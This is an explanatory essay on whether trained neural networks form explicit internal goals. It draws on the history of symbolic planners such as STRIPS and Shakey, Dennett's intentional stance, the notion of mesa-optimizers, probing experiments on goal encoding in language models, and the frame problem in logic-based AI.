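# What the decline of symbolic planners implies for whether learned systems form explicit goals

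## What it means for a system to have an explicit goal

A symbolic planner is a program that takes a start state, a goal and a list of possible actions, all written in a formal language, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Much early research on artificial intelligence (AI) went into such programs. STRIPS, one of the best known, dates from 1971. Its users gave it a goal as a logical formula, so anyone could find out what the program was working towards by reading the formula.

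Most AI systems today are neural networks, large webs of simple arithmetic units. They get their abilities from training, which adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another, until the outputs score well on some measure. Nobody writes a goal into the weights, but trained networks win at chess, find their way through mazes and finish long programming jobs, and people readily describe them as having goals. Do such networks form internal goals, something like the planner's formula? The rise and decline of the planners seems to bear on this question, but people have drawn opposite conclusions from it, partly because "having a goal" can mean several different things.

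### Five places where a goal can be

An explicit goal is a stored description of a wanted outcome that the system reads when it chooses what to do. Planners are the plainest example. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) uses a toy world where the goal might be the formula ¬hungry(dog), meaning the dog is not hungry. The program represents each situation as a list of facts (the dog is in the bedroom, the dog is hungry, the dog is brown) and treats anything missing from the list as false. It checks the formula against this list to see whether it has reached the goal. The formula covers every situation in which the dog is not hungry, wherever the dog is, so nobody has to list those situations separately.

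A designer can also build a system to serve a goal without storing a description of the goal in it. Suppose a hospital paints arrows on its floors to lead visitors from the entrance to the X-ray department. The painter chose each arrow with the destination in mind, but the arrow shows only a direction. This is a compiled goal, meaning the designer built it into the control rules and the system uses no stored description of it at run time.

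When people talk about a trained system's goal, they often mean the reward or another score that the training algorithm computes. This score is the base objective, the quantity that training optimizes. For a language model, a network trained to continue text, it may be accuracy in predicting the next word. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that the system's output no longer depends on the base objective once training is over. Deleting the scoring code would not change how the finished network behaves. The reward shaped the network's weights, but that does not establish whether the weights contain any description of it.

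The prompt, the text that a user gives a language model, can also contain a goal. "Find the bug in this file" describes a wanted outcome in ordinary English, and the model has access to that description throughout the task. The goal is explicitly present as data, though a person put it there.

The remaining place for a goal is outside the system, in an observer's description of its behaviour, and this location causes most of the confusion.

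### The chess program and its queen

In *Brainstorms*, the philosopher Dennett (1981) recalled a chess program's designer criticizing a rival program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program contained explicit representations at many levels, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from the program's other computations.

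The designer was taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways to predict what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance uses the thing's material and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes that it will do what its maker designed it to do, which is how people predict an alarm clock without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone taking the intentional stance treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player takes this stance when predicting that the computer will leave a knight alone because taking it would lose a rook.

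For Dennett, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense. This seems far too generous because, as he admits, even a lectern could pass for an agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. He replies that attributing beliefs to the lectern predicts nothing people did not already know, whereas the stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do. He also denies that goals are a matter of taste, because although people can choose whether to take the stance, how well it works is an objective fact about the system. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies the criterion to current AI, arguing that if ascribing agency to these systems is useful, that is at least good evidence that they really are intentional agents.

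Dennett aimed his chess story at Jerry Fodor, who held that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like representations in the head. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor replied by distinguishing representations from the rules that operate on them. He held that a mental state must involve an explicit representation if it has causal effects, but that a rule may be built in. The chess program never consults a rule about its queen, so there was no reason to expect one in its memory. An older Stanford Encyclopedia entry on the same hypothesis compares this distinction to the one between data and a program, which is close to the difference between an explicit goal and a compiled one.

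The two philosophers could agree about everything inside the chess program and still disagree about whether it had a belief. With trained networks, the dispute is about what is inside, and the intentional stance cannot settle that dispute. Dennett accepted this limit. He imagined two robots, Ruth and Sally, whose programs compute differently but always produce the same behaviour, and held that they share all their beliefs.

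His robots behave the same way in every possible situation, but two networks with equal training scores may not. Suppose one visitor follows painted arrows to a hospital's X-ray department, and another uses a floor plan with the department marked on it. Both arrive every day until the department moves. After that, only the visitor with the floor plan can get there, by correcting a single mark. Where a system represents its goal can therefore affect how it behaves when circumstances change.

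Measuring behaviour more precisely does not solve the problem. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) examined a proposal to score a system's goal-directedness by how well its actions can be predicted by assuming that it is optimizing some goal. They imagined a mouse in a maze where every path ends in the same black hole. Wandering at random then looks identical to pursuing the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how the modeller sets up the problem.

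### Search, world models and mesa-optimizers

Search means generating several candidate actions or plans, scoring them and choosing the best. For example, a chess program might try thirty legal moves, rate the position after each and play the move with the highest rating. Search usually needs a world model, which is whatever a system uses to predict the results of its actions. For a route-finding program, the world model is a road map with distances.

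A policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Every system that acts has one, whatever goes on inside it; "brake when the light is red" is part of a driver's policy. A model-free agent is one that its designers trained by reward without building in a world model or a planner, such as a program that learns a video game from only the screen and the score. The term describes only what the designers built, so a model-free agent may still have learned a world model during training.

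Hubinger and colleagues use the word "optimizer" only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. They grant that an observer can always credit the cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, but this is about as informative as saying that a lectern wants to stay put.

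A mesa-optimizer is a trained system that itself searches over options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because this optimizer sits below the one that trained it.) For example, a maze-running network might try out several paths within its own layers and select the one that ends at the exit. The objective it uses for scoring, called its mesa-objective, is found by training and not specified by a programmer, so it can differ from the base objective, which is the one used to train the system.

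Dennett's chess program was probably an optimizer in this sense, since chess programs of the period generally searched through moves and scored positions. Its code contained some kind of objective, but not one about queens. So a system can have one explicit goal while an observer usefully attributes to it another goal that isn't stored anywhere in the system.

### Three tests

A system passes the decoding test if an investigator can read the goal from it. In a planner, the investigator can simply print a variable. In a neural network, this usually takes a probe, a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from the network's activations, which are the numbers its units produce while it runs. Passing this test alone is weak evidence of an explicit goal, because a system can store information that doesn't affect what it does. For example, a navigation device may keep a readable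 log of last year's destinations that has no effect on today's route.

The causal test is whether behaviour depends on the goal the investigator has read from the system's internal state. With networks, investigators usually test this by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A change in behaviour alone is not enough. For example, painting over one directional arrow in a hospital changes where visitors go, but only by getting them lost, which doesn't show that the arrow contained the destination.

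A system passes the replacement test if, when a new goal is put in place of the old one, the rest of the system serves the new goal. The painted arrows fail outright, because if the X-ray department moves, somebody has to repaint the arrows at the corners.

John McCarthy's simplest example of a machine with mental qualities was a household thermostat that turns the heat off a degree above its setting and on a degree below (*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, 1979). He credited it with three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK, while conceding that nobody needs any of this to understand a thermostat. By the definition used here, the thermostat has an explicit goal, even though it does no search. Its setting can be read on the dial. Raising the setting from 18 to 21 degrees makes the boiler come on when it otherwise would not,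 and the sensor, switch and boiler serve the new setting without modification.

But this goal is very limited. The thermostat can be set to any temperature on its dial, but it can't be set to keep the air dry or to provide warmth only when somebody is home. Even the fact that the setting represents a temperature depends largely on the wiring. Dennett observes that the same controller, attached to other sensors and switches, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. The replacement test is therefore a matter of degree, and the useful question is how many different goals the rest of the system can serve.

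A route-finding program can serve a great many. A standard method, A*, keeps a list of partly explored routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

f = g + h

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight line to the destination. A route that has used 6 kilometres and ends 3 from the destination scores 9, and the program extends it before one that scores 11. If the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, A* returns a shortest route. The destination is a stored entry that anyone can read. Changing it changes the route in a predictable way, and any other place on the map will do as a replacement, with the map and the search procedure left exactly as they were.

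A small change to the program complicates this result. Suppose that, to save time, a programmer replaces the straight-line estimate with a precomputed table of distances to one favourite destination. The program still checks the stored entry to see whether it has arrived. But if it is given a new destination, the table steers the search towards the old one. On an ordinary map the program will still reach the new destination, but it may search more than it needs to and return a longer route than necessary. The goal is partly explicit, in the stored entry, and partly compiled into the table. There is no obvious reason to expect a trained network to represent its goal more cleanly.

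*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a coding language model that closely match the three tests. The prompt listed several small programming tasks, and the model wrote code for them in order. From 122 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to the current position, the researchers could obtain a plain-English description of the next task three tokens (roughly, word fragments) before its code began. The description was right about 90 percent of the time. When they moved the same signal into a half-written program in another programming language, the model usually carried out the same operation there. When they used a broader set of 250 heads and swapped what those heads read from the task list, the model switched to the substituted task about 94 percent of the time. The model seems to reread the list repeatedly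 as it writes, whereas a person might keep an intention in mind. It therefore passes the three tests, but for a goal that came from its prompt. The experiments were not designed to show whether training also left it with goals of its own.

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that tests for goals leave the goal ambiguous, whether they examine behaviour or internals. A mouse heading for a piece of cheese may be after that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a probe whose output is "cheese" may be detecting any of these goals. Investigators can distinguish the goals only in situations where each would produce a different result, and there is always a finer distinction that nobody has tried. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. It seems safer to conclude only that a test result holds for the alternatives the investigators compared.

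### Two opposite inferences

On one reading of the history, explicit goals proved to be a poor engineering choice. In much of AI, programs that stored a goal and searched for a way to reach it gave way to systems without one. Training keeps whatever scores well, and there is no reason to expect it to favour a design that engineers found inadequate. Trained networks should therefore turn out to be large collections of well-tuned habits, such as bringing the queen out early in chess, with no stored goal behind them. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this position when they question the assumption that internal goals cause goal-directed behaviour at all, but they draw on biology and do not rely on the decline of symbolic planners.

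Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same history. A system that stores a goal and searches for ways to reach it can handle situations nobody prepared for, which is useful in almost any task. Engineers struggled because they had to write the goals and search by hand, and training removes that labour. On this view, goals and search are so useful that training will rediscover them. In the best-known version of this argument, Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a trained system may come to perform optimization because doing so helps with the task, but that the conditions under which this happens were very poorly understood.

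In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a similar argument about thought in general. They noted that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and argued that only a system of structured symbols guarantees this. They concluded that neural networks either contain such a system, and so are just a new way of implementing it, or are wrong as a theory of the mind. According to the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, some network researchers readily accepted that they were implementing a symbol system, while others denied that thought is so regular, or that regularity requires symbols.

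The disagreement about goals is about which part of the planner failed. A planner combined a stored goal, a search procedure and a handwritten description of the world. If the stored goal was the problem, there is little reason to expect it to return. If the handwritten description was the problem, a system that learns its own world model might do very well with a goal and a search procedure added. The two views also lead to different predictions about the replacement test. Under the first, investigators should keep finding networks with no goal to replace, and under the second, they should find more and more networks that pass, especially among those trained on varied tasks.

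## STRIPS and the robot Shakey: a goal written as a formula

STRIPS took its method from an older program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built in the first decade of AI research. GPS worked by means-ends analysis. It compared the current situation with the goal, picked a difference between them and looked for an action that would reduce it. If that action wasn't possible yet, making it possible became a new goal, and the program applied the same method to that goal. Someone in Oslo who wants to be in Rome can reduce the difference by flying, but flying requires a ticket, so the next goal is to get one.

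STRIPS also drew on logic. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, Cordell Green had been producing robot plans with only a theorem prover, a program that works out whether one formula follows from others. This approach worked only for very simple problems. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) used a theorem prover to answer questions about a single situation and means-ends analysis to choose the actions that led from one situation to the next. STRIPS easily solved a puzzle about gathering three boxes in one place, whereas Green's program had solved only a version that needed two actions.

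STRIPS planned the actions of Shakey, a robot that SRI researchers worked on from 1966 to 1972. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) describes the robot as a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, with a television camera, a range-finder and touch-sensitive feelers. The camera shook whenever the cart moved, which gave the robot its name. Shakey had no arm and could only push things. A mainframe computer controlled it by radio as it moved around a few rooms containing large boxes and wedges.

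*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984), a collection of the project's reports, describes five layers of control. The vehicle and its radio link formed the bottom layer. The second layer contained simple commands, such as rolling forward two feet, and the third contained prewritten routines for jobs such as getting through a doorway. STRIPS, the fourth layer, combined these routines into plans, and a program named PLANEX, the fifth, carried out the plans.

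### Facts, goals and operators

STRIPS represented a situation as a set of formulas, such as inroom(ROBOT, R1), which means that the robot is in room R1. The goal was a formula in the same language. To send the robot to room R2, a user gave STRIPS the formula inroom(ROBOT, R2). STRIPS then searched for a sequence of actions leading to a situation in which its theorem prover could prove that formula.

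For this it needed to know what each of the robot's routines would do. The researchers supplied that knowledge as operators, one for each routine. An operator has a precondition, which must hold before the action is possible, a delete list of facts that the action makes false, and an add list of facts that it makes true. Whenever the precondition holds, applying the operator gives

new state = (old state − delete list) + add list

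Anything not on an action's add or delete list stays as it was. When the robot goes through a door, the boxes it leaves behind stay where they were, and nobody has to write a formula for that. This convention was a practical way around the frame problem, the problem of stating what an action leaves unchanged.

### Fetching a box from the next room

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give an example in which the robot has to fetch a box. (Their version has a third room, which plays no part in the solution.) The robot starts in room R1, the box is in room R2, and door D1 joins the two rooms. The starting state contains these facts:

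- inroom(ROBOT, R1)
- inroom(BOX1, R2)
- box(BOX1)
- connects(D1, R1, R2)

It also contains a general rule that a door leading from one room to another leads back again. The goal is

∃x [box(x) ∧ inroom(x, R1)]

which means that there is something that is a box and is in R1. The formula doesn't mention BOX1, so any box would do.

Two operators are available. The lower-case words in brackets are blanks, which STRIPS fills in with particular doors, rooms and objects.

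| Operator | Precondition | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| gothru(door, from, to) | inroom(ROBOT, from), connects(door, from, to) | the robot's old location | inroom(ROBOT, to) |
| pushthru(thing, door, from, to) | inroom(thing, from), inroom(ROBOT, from), connects(door, from, to) | the old locations of the robot and the thing | inroom(ROBOT, to), inroom(thing, to) |

STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the starting state. The state includes the fact that BOX1 is a box, but not inroom(BOX1, R1), so the proof is incomplete. STRIPS uses this unfinished proof as the difference between the state and the goal. It then searches the add lists for an operator that could supply the missing fact and finds pushthru, with BOX1 as the object to push and R1 as the destination.

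STRIPS makes the precondition of pushthru a subgoal. The robot and the box must be in the same room, and a door must lead from that room to R1. The box is in R2 and D1 leads from R2 to R1, so only inroom(ROBOT, R2) is missing. The operator gothru can make that true, and its own precondition already holds because the robot is in R1 and D1 leads to R2. STRIPS applies gothru to its set of facts, finds that the subgoal now holds, and applies pushthru. The original goal then follows from the updated facts.

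| State | Robot | Box | Does the goal follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | inroom(ROBOT, R1) | inroom(BOX1, R2) | No |
| After gothru(D1, R1, R2) | inroom(ROBOT, R2) | inroom(BOX1, R2) | No |
| After pushthru(BOX1, D1, R2, R1) | inroom(ROBOT, R1) | inroom(BOX1, R1) | Yes |

The robot hasn't moved yet, because STRIPS has only been calculating with formulas. Even in this simple example, pushthru is another candidate for getting the robot into R2, since pushing something through a door takes the robot through too. It is useless here because R1 contains nothing to push. With more rooms and objects, many operators look relevant at each step. STRIPS kept the alternatives in a tree and chose which to develop next using a score based partly on how many subgoals remained and how complicated the unfinished proof was.

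### PLANEX and the real floor

A plan that works on formulas may still fail when the robot carries it out, because objects slip off the push bar and doors turn out to be shut. Replanning after every action would have been too slow, so PLANEX worked out in advance which facts the remaining steps depended on at each point in the plan. The researchers called each set a kernel.

The plan for fetching the box has three kernels. Before the robot goes through the door, it must be in R1 and the box in R2, with D1 joining the rooms. Before the push, the robot and the box must both be in R2, again with D1 joining the rooms. At the end, the box must be in R1. None of the kernels includes the direction the robot is facing, so PLANEX ignores it.

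After each action, PLANEX checked the kernels in reverse order, starting with the goal, and stopped at the first one that held. If the robot had failed to get through the door and was still in R1, PLANEX would repeat the step. If somebody had meanwhile carried the box into R1, the goal would already hold and PLANEX would do nothing more. If no kernel held, PLANEX called STRIPS for a new plan.

*Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes a longer case, which is an anticipated scenario rather than a recorded run. The robot has to bring three boxes together, but its world model puts one box in the wrong place, omits another object and lists a closed door as open. The robot bumps into the unlisted object, adds it to the model and tries again. It finds that two boxes are already side by side, so PLANEX skips the push that would have joined them. When the robot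 reaches the closed door, no kernel still holds. PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, and STRIPS finds a detour through another room that rejoins the old plan just before its last step.

The 1972 system could also save a plan for later use, with blanks in place of particular rooms, doors and boxes. Nilsson's collection describes an experiment that used such a plan, which the team later carried out and filmed. A user typed an English command to block a certain door with box 2, and a translation program turned it into the formula blocked(DPDPCLK, RCLK, BOX2). STRIPS produced a general plan for crossing two rooms and blocking a door. It then filled in the blanks that the goal formula determined and left the others for PLANEX to fill in while the robot was on its way. When the robot met a box that the experimenters had put in its path, PLANEX could choose a different room and different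 doors and continue with the same plan. The goal formula still determined the plan's destination, even though a saved plan of this sort looks like a habit.

### The three tests

The goal in STRIPS is easy to decode because anyone can print the formula. It also affects behaviour, because STRIPS selects each operator based on what is missing from a proof of that formula.

The 1971 paper contains what is in effect a replacement test. Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS three problems with the same operators and the same description of a corridor with four rooms, changing only the goal formula. The goals were that a light switch is on, that three boxes are next to each other, and that the robot is at a certain spot in another room. STRIPS found plans of six, four and five steps, taking between 66 and 123 seconds for each. It also replaced its own goal several times while solving each problem, since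 each subgoal was a new formula for the same machinery to work on.

STRIPS passes all three tests because its designers gave the goal its own place in the program and wrote everything else to work with whatever formula they put there. This is not evidence that a system would develop this arrangement without a designer, but STRIPS is a clear standard to compare trained networks against.

Even here, the replacement test has limits. A user could ask only for things the formulas had words for, so a goal about the colour of a box was impossible until someone added a word for colour. STRIPS also checked the formula only against the state at the end of the plan, so a user could not ask it to get the box and keep the doorway clear while doing so.

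The light switch shows another limit. It was high on a wall, so the plan had the robot climb onto a box to reach it, and the real robot could neither climb boxes nor work switches. STRIPS served the new goal, but Shakey as a whole could not have done so. (The plan was also a little silly. The robot was to climb onto the box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back on.)

Not every goal in Shakey was a formula. The vehicle would not move while one of its feelers was touching something, unless a command had switched this reflex off. The reflex presumably served to prevent damage, but it used no stored description of damage or of avoiding it. In this report's terms, it was a compiled goal, and changing the formula given to STRIPS would not have changed it.

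### What people had to supply

The goal formula was usable only because people had already written everything it referred to. For the filmed experiment, Shakey's world model started with 170 formulas describing, for example, which doors joined which rooms and where the walls stood. The researchers wrote both the operators and the routines that moved the robot by hand. They also had to make sure that the two agreed, because an add list that included an effect the routine didn't produce would lead to plans that failed.

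Shakey also needed a way to turn camera images into symbols. According to Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, the team had planned to use existing computer vision techniques but found very few and had to develop its own. Nilsson's collection explains how one routine found the position of a box. The routine pointed the camera at the place where the world model put the box, used the model to work out where the floor met the wall in the picture, and erased everything above that line. It divided the rest into regions and identified the floor by area, shape, brightness and position. It then chose the neighbouring regions most likely to be faces of the box, found the lower corners and converted them into floor coordinates, which it added to the model as a new fact about the box.

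The researchers simplified the rooms to suit these routines. They painted the boxes plain red, grey or white and put a dark strip along the bottom of the light-coloured walls. Even so, the texture of the floor tiles set off false alarms when they first ran a program to check that the way ahead was clear.

STRIPS would have produced the same plan if R1 and R2 had stood for warehouses and BOX1 for a crate, much as the controller in Dennett's thermostat example could have regulated a water tank. BOX1 referred to a particular painted box because people had written vision and pushing routines that connected the symbol to that box. Nobody builds these connections for a trained network, so if it has a goal, training must also have produced whatever connects that goal to things in the world.

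In their retrospective, Fikes and Nilsson acknowledge several limits of their program. STRIPS assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took effectively no time, and that nothing in the world changed except through the planned actions. PLANEX could handle some surprises, but only after they had happened. It treated sensor readings as correct even when they contradicted a kernel, and when it lacked the information to determine whether a fact held, it did not have the robot check.

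Search was a further limit. In 1971 the two had warned that a problem too far beyond the system's known abilities would produce more combinations than it could search. These complaints all concern the description of the world and the work of searching it, not the storing of the goal as a formula. In the retrospective, the two are harshest about the rule that whatever an operator doesn't mention stays the same. They wrote that this was "vague and flawed" as an answer to the frame problem, and it was many years before anyone gave it a precise meaning.

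## The frame problem: what a planner must know besides its goal

A planner can use a goal formula only if it can predict the outcome of a plan. To check whether the plan reaches the goal, it has to work out what will be true after the last step, and most of that will have been true from the start.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) tried to prove in logic that one person could get into conversation with another by looking up a number and dialling it. Their premises were that the caller has a phone book and a telephone, that the book lists the other person, that this person is at home, and that dialling the number of somebody at home starts a conversation. The conclusion didn't follow, because the premises didn't establish that the caller would still have the telephone, or that the other person would still be at home,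 after the caller looked up the number.

To prove that a plan for making a phone call will work, a planner needs a formula stating that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Such formulas, which state what an action leaves unchanged, are called frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number needed at almost M × N for M actions and N properties, because most actions leave most properties alone.

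If a household robot has 20 actions and its world has 100 properties, there are 2,000 pairs of an action and a property. If each action changes three properties, the designer has to write 60 formulas about what changes and 1,940 about what stays the same, and none of them refers to a goal. Each additional action of the same sort adds another 97 formulas about what stays the same. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, count about twice as many of these, since a property can stay true or stay false.

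### Letting things stay as they are

STRIPS avoids this long list by assuming that any fact an operator doesn't mention stays the same, but this rule fails when an action has side effects. Suppose a book is lying on BOX1 when Shakey pushes the box from R2 into R1. The operator pushthru changes only the recorded locations of the robot and the box, so the book is still recorded as being in R2. Somebody could add a clause for objects resting on other objects, but objects tied together with string would need another.

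Researchers call this the ramification problem. Another Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, on logic in AI, gives the example of a suitcase with two locks. Undoing the left lock opens the suitcase only if the right lock is already undone, so no fixed list of effects for "undo the left lock" is always correct.

Logicians wanted to state the principle behind the STRIPS rule, that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is some reason to think otherwise. They call it the common-sense law of inertia. Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a conclusion, so it can't express this law. Moving an object normally doesn't change its colour, but it does if the object lands in a pot of paint. If a program has proved in classical logic that the object is still red, adding the fact about the paint can't undo the proof.

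A nonmonotonic logic lets a new fact cancel an old conclusion. *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (Hanks and McDermott, 1986) illustrates this with a student who usually meets an advisor on Thursdays. The student assumes that next Thursday will be typical, but drops that assumption after hearing that the advisor will be away.

McCarthy's way of doing this was called circumscription. For the frame problem, he added a notion of abnormality and one general rule:

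if f is true in situation s, and event e is not abnormal for f in s, then f is still true after e

The logic then assumes no more abnormalities than the facts require. Someone has to write down that going to sleep is abnormal with respect to being awake, because it changes that fact, but doesn't have to write anything about eating breakfast, which leaves it unchanged.

### The Yale shooting problem

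Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, tried this method on a very short story. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a person. They gave the logic four premises:

- The person is alive at the start.
- After loading, the gun is loaded.
- Shooting with a loaded gun leaves the person dead, and is abnormal for being alive.
- Whatever is true stays true through an event, unless the event is abnormal for it.

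Reading the story forwards gives the intended result. The gun is loaded, it stays loaded during the wait, and the shot kills the person. This requires one abnormality, at the shot.

But the premises also allow a second version, in which the shot was normal and the person survived it. In that case, the gun can't have been loaded when it was fired. Since it was loaded before the wait, it must have become unloaded during the wait. This version also requires one abnormality, in the wait rather than the shot.

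| | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | alive | alive |
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends the person's being alive | the wait ends the gun's being loaded |

No model of the premises has zero abnormalities, so neither of these models can be reduced further. Circumscription supports only conclusions that hold in both, and the two agree only that the person is alive or dead in the final situation. A planner that had to bring down a target this way could not prove that its plan would work, even if its goal and all its facts were correct.

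Hanks and McDermott found the same failure in two other nonmonotonic logics. They argued that the logics lacked any preference about time. People reading the story assume that abnormal things happen as late as possible, so they never consider that the gun might unload itself. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had each proposed a logic with such a preference built in. Hanks and McDermott objected that a researcher would already have to know the right conclusions to choose the axiom that produced them, so the axiom would explain very little. They also pointed out that the preference is sometimes wrong. If several years had passed before the shot, it would be sensible to doubt that the gun was still loaded.

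### One axiom for each property

Raymond Reiter's solution needs only classical logic. Reiter (1991), in *The Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus*, called it "A Simple Solution (Sometimes)". The designer writes one formula for each property, covering every way in which it can change. Brachman and Levesque give its general form, the successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ≡ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

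Here do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. P is the condition under which the action makes F true, and N is the condition under which it makes F false. So F is true afterwards exactly when the action made it true, or when it was already true and the action didn't make it false.

Their example is the property of being broken. An object is broken after an action if and only if

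- the action was dropping it, and it is fragile, or
- the action was a bomb exploding next to it, or
- it was broken already, and the action was not repairing it.

If a robot drops an intact glass vase, the first clause implies that the vase is now broken. If the robot then opens a window, that isn't a drop, an explosion or a repair, so the last clause implies that the vase is still broken, and nobody has to write a formula about windows and vases.

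The same treatment rules out the model in which the gun unloads itself. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the action didn't unload it. Waiting doesn't unload the gun, so it is still loaded when it is fired, and that model now contradicts an axiom.

For the robot with 20 actions and 100 properties, Reiter's method needs 100 of these axioms, 20 more for when each action is possible, and some formulas to keep the names of actions distinct. But the designer has to know every way in which each property can change. If the designer forgets that bombs can break a vase, the model will predict that the vase survives an explosion. Each action must also have a definite outcome, so the method can't represent actions such as tossing a coin.

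A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean less work for the program. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the representational part of the frame problem, but treats the inferential part as a separate task. If the program has to carry all 100 properties through a ten-step plan, it must make 1,000 small inferences, nearly all of them just to establish that a property hasn't changed. STRIPS avoids this by changing only the affected entries, which Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy.

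In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the frame problem, Murray Shanahan calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved". He grants that a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain effects, continuous change and side effects, but he considers several existing solutions good enough for logic-based AI research.

### Three robots and a bomb

Philosophers used the name "frame problem" for a much larger problem. Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels*, introduced it with a story about a robot, R1, whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knew this, but hadn't worked out that pulling the wagon would bring the bomb along.

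The designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes after it has proved that pulling out the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, while it is still working on a proof about how often the wheels will turn. Their third robot, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. The bomb explodes while it sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore.

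A better axiom about wagons might have saved R1. It would not have helped the other two robots, because they could draw correct conclusions but could not find the useful ones in time.

Dennett also considered whether learning would solve the problem. He imagined giving R1D1 perfect knowledge of probabilities, including a 0.7864 chance that the wheels will make a noise and a 0.997 chance that the bomb will stay on the moving wagon. The robot would still have to pick out the probability about the bomb from all the others. Dennett compared it to a walking encyclopedia that walks over a cliff despite all it knows about cliffs. Training might likewise give a system excellent knowledge of the world without making the right piece of it available at the right moment.

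Fodor thought the difficulty went deeper, because there is no limit, fixed in advance, on what might bear on a belief. Dreyfus, a philosopher and longtime critic of AI, used betting on horses as an example. A bettor can usually get by with considering the horse's age and past performance, the jockey and the competition. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner, and either could decide the race.

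Fast retrieval doesn't remove this difficulty. As Shanahan notes, a search engine can find in a fraction of a second every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". The puzzle is how a system could discover that the two were worth looking up together. Fodor described the frame problem as an engineer's view of "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He concluded that it was a fundamental barrier to explaining this kind of thought as computation, which was awkward for his own theory of sentence-like representations.

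Fodor also argued that the law of inertia, which relies on most things staying the same, works only with a sensible choice of properties. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on, so turning off the fridge changes a fact about every particle in the universe. This is a minor problem for a planner, because its designers pick a small set of properties and leave out fridgeons. Nobody picks the properties for a trained network, so training has to find a usable set.

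Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, doubts that it helps to let a robot stop thinking early and accept that, like people, it will overlook things. A cut-off that ignores relevance may discard the bomb as readily as the colour of the walls, while one that takes account of relevance relies on the ability that needed explaining.

### The charge against representations

Dreyfus blamed the failure on the whole idea of guiding action by stored descriptions. He argued that a system built this way faces a regress. To recognize two dots in a picture as eyes, a program must already have recognized a face. To pick out the face from the shadows, it needs a wider context, such as a scene in somebody's home, which it must also recognize by its relevant features. If the program needs a rule to recognize each context, and a context to choose each rule, it can never get started.

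In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) took his alternative from the philosophers Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. He held that skilled people respond directly to what matters in a situation. When a classroom gets too warm, a teacher feels drawn to open a window and never considers the chalk dust in the corners. Past experience has changed how the room looks to the teacher, so there is no list of facts to sort through.

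He applied this to goals as well. In skilled activity, he wrote, "one doesn't need a mental representation of one's goal". People feel a tension when something is slightly off and move to reduce it, without having to know what the best position would be. He compared this to a plane that gets a stronger radio signal the further it strays off course, so that keeping the signal weak is enough to keep the plane on course.

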